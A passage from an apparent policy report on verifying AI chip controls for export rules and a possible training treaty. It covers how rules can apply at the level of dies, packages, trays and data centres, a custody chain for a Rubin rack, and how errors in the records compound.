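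The choice between chips and facilities therefore depends on who owns the hardware and how long the rule has to last. A treaty that began next year could realistically place most of its controls only on facilities, because existing chips were not built for such controls. Building licence checks and better enclosures into later chips would give the parties some protection if inspections ended.

### Linking several units

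The rules can apply to different units for different purposes. US export rules already use three: BIS vets dies at the foundry, measures packages by TPP when they are exported, and adds up the TPP of a data centre to control remote access. FIPS practice is similar, in that NIST added guidance in July 2024 on certified modules that are embedded in, or bound to, other modules.

The number of units a rule needs depends on its purpose. To catch smuggling, officials need to count packages and know roughly where they are, so a well-protected key in each package is almost enough. Reporting large training runs requires a measure of use, which a cloud company can supply for its whole data centre. A treaty limiting training between rivals needs all these jobs done at once, and the system's security then depends partly on the links between units.

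For a Rubin rack under such a treaty, the chain might look like this:

1. The packaging company records which two compute dies are in each package, and NVIDIA certifies the package's key.
2. The company that assembles and seals a tray records its four GPU keys and two CPU keys with the number of the seal.
3. The operator declares which trays are in which rack and building. Inspectors check the seals, and timed replies confirm the region.
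4. Meters on the dies report operations through the package, and an electricity meter for the building provides an independent check.

Each part of this chain uses the unit that suits it, and each check can reveal problems that another misses. If an owner copied a GPU's key, the reports might look normal, but the inspectors' count or the electricity bill might not match them. An owner who hid a rack from the inspectors would have to explain why 72 registered keys had stopped reporting.

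The records that link the units need as much protection as the hardware. If the register still lists a replaced tray's GPUs as being in the building, their owner could use them elsewhere and pass off their absence as a clerical delay. Small error rates also add up. If each of three links in the chain had the wrong record for 0.1 percent of packages, about 300 packages in a stock of 100,000 would be recorded in the wrong place. Three hundred Rubin GPUs have a combined TPP of 42 million, three and a half times the level at which BIS requires a licence to supply Chinese companies from a data centre abroad.

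Someone also has to be responsible for each link. The foundry knows the dies, the packaging company knows the packages, the server maker knows the trays, and only the operator knows where the hardware is now. In a domestic system, a regulator could require all four to report to one register. Under a treaty, some of these companies would be in the other side's territory, and the parties would have to agree on who could inspect the companies' records as well as their facilities.
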